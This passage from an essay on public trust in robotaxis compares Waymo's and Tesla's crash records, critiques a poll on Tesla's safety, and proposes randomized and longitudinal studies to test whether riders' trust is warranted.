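Tesla's record is too short and too mixed to compare properly. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla's service early that year had a person in the car and remote operators as a further backup. A safety driver prevents some crashes that the software would have caused, so miles driven with one are weak evidence about the software alone. Tesla also needs many more driverless miles. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have only about two crashes causing serious injury or death in 10 million miles, so even a record of no such crashes over that distance would be very weak evidence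 of safety.

The right attitude is therefore to be fairly confident in Waymo and unsure about Tesla. Respondents to the March poll seemed to have a similar attitude. After seeing Tesla's crash record next to Waymo's, 87% were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, and 69% said the record made them less likely to ride in one.

This is weak evidence of resolution. Hawkins gives no matching ratings of Waymo, so nobody can calculate the difference in trust between the two. The pollsters first showed people the records, which most of the public has never seen. And many people already disliked Tesla. Gizmodo's *Tesla Is the Least Trusted EV in the U.S., Survey Finds* reports that in 2025, 26% of Americans had a positive view of the company and 39% a negative one. Someone who dislikes its chief executive, Elon Musk, might say that almost any information made her less likely to ride.

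A better poll would have randomly assigned people to see Waymo's true crash record under Waymo's name, the same record under Tesla's name, or no record. If people trusted the record much less under Tesla's name, they would be judging mostly the brand. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the record shown under Tesla's name was Waymo's.

### Warranted or merely correct

San Franciscans who think a Waymo is less likely than a human driver to hurt someone are correct. Every method supports that belief, including the independent one, although the size of the advantage in their city is uncertain. The polls can't show whether their trust would fall if the cars got worse, but that trust is probably warranted in part. Supporters give safety as their main reason, and support rose after a worse operator left. But people in Los Angeles have far less confidence in the same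 company despite its good record there, and passengers mostly judge the cars by things a dangerous car could do just as well.

Two studies together would come close to settling it. In the first, researchers would recruit 2,000 people in the Bay Area who have never ridden in a robotaxi and give a random half of them ten free rides. They would also show the institute's crash figures to a random half of each group. Before and after, they would ask everyone: "Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, how many would Waymo's cars have?" Like-for-like comparisons suggest that the true answer for San Francisco is between about 10 and 25. Suppose the average answer starts at 80, and drops by 40 after the rides but by only 5 after people see the figures. Their trust would then be closer to the truth, but mostly because riding had made them comfortable.

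The second study would follow the same people in several cities for some years, asking them every three months how much they trust each operator by name, while independent researchers tracked each operator's crashes. Researchers could not change the cars' reliability on purpose, so the study would rely on changes brought by new operators and software updates. If Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, it should have about 35 injury crashes every three months, so researchers would soon notice if its rate doubled. If San Franciscans heard about the increase and still gave the same answer a year later, their trust would have been unwarranted even in the years when it was correct. Regular questions would also show whether the next blackout makes people lose trust in the cars altogether or only in how they handle an emergency.
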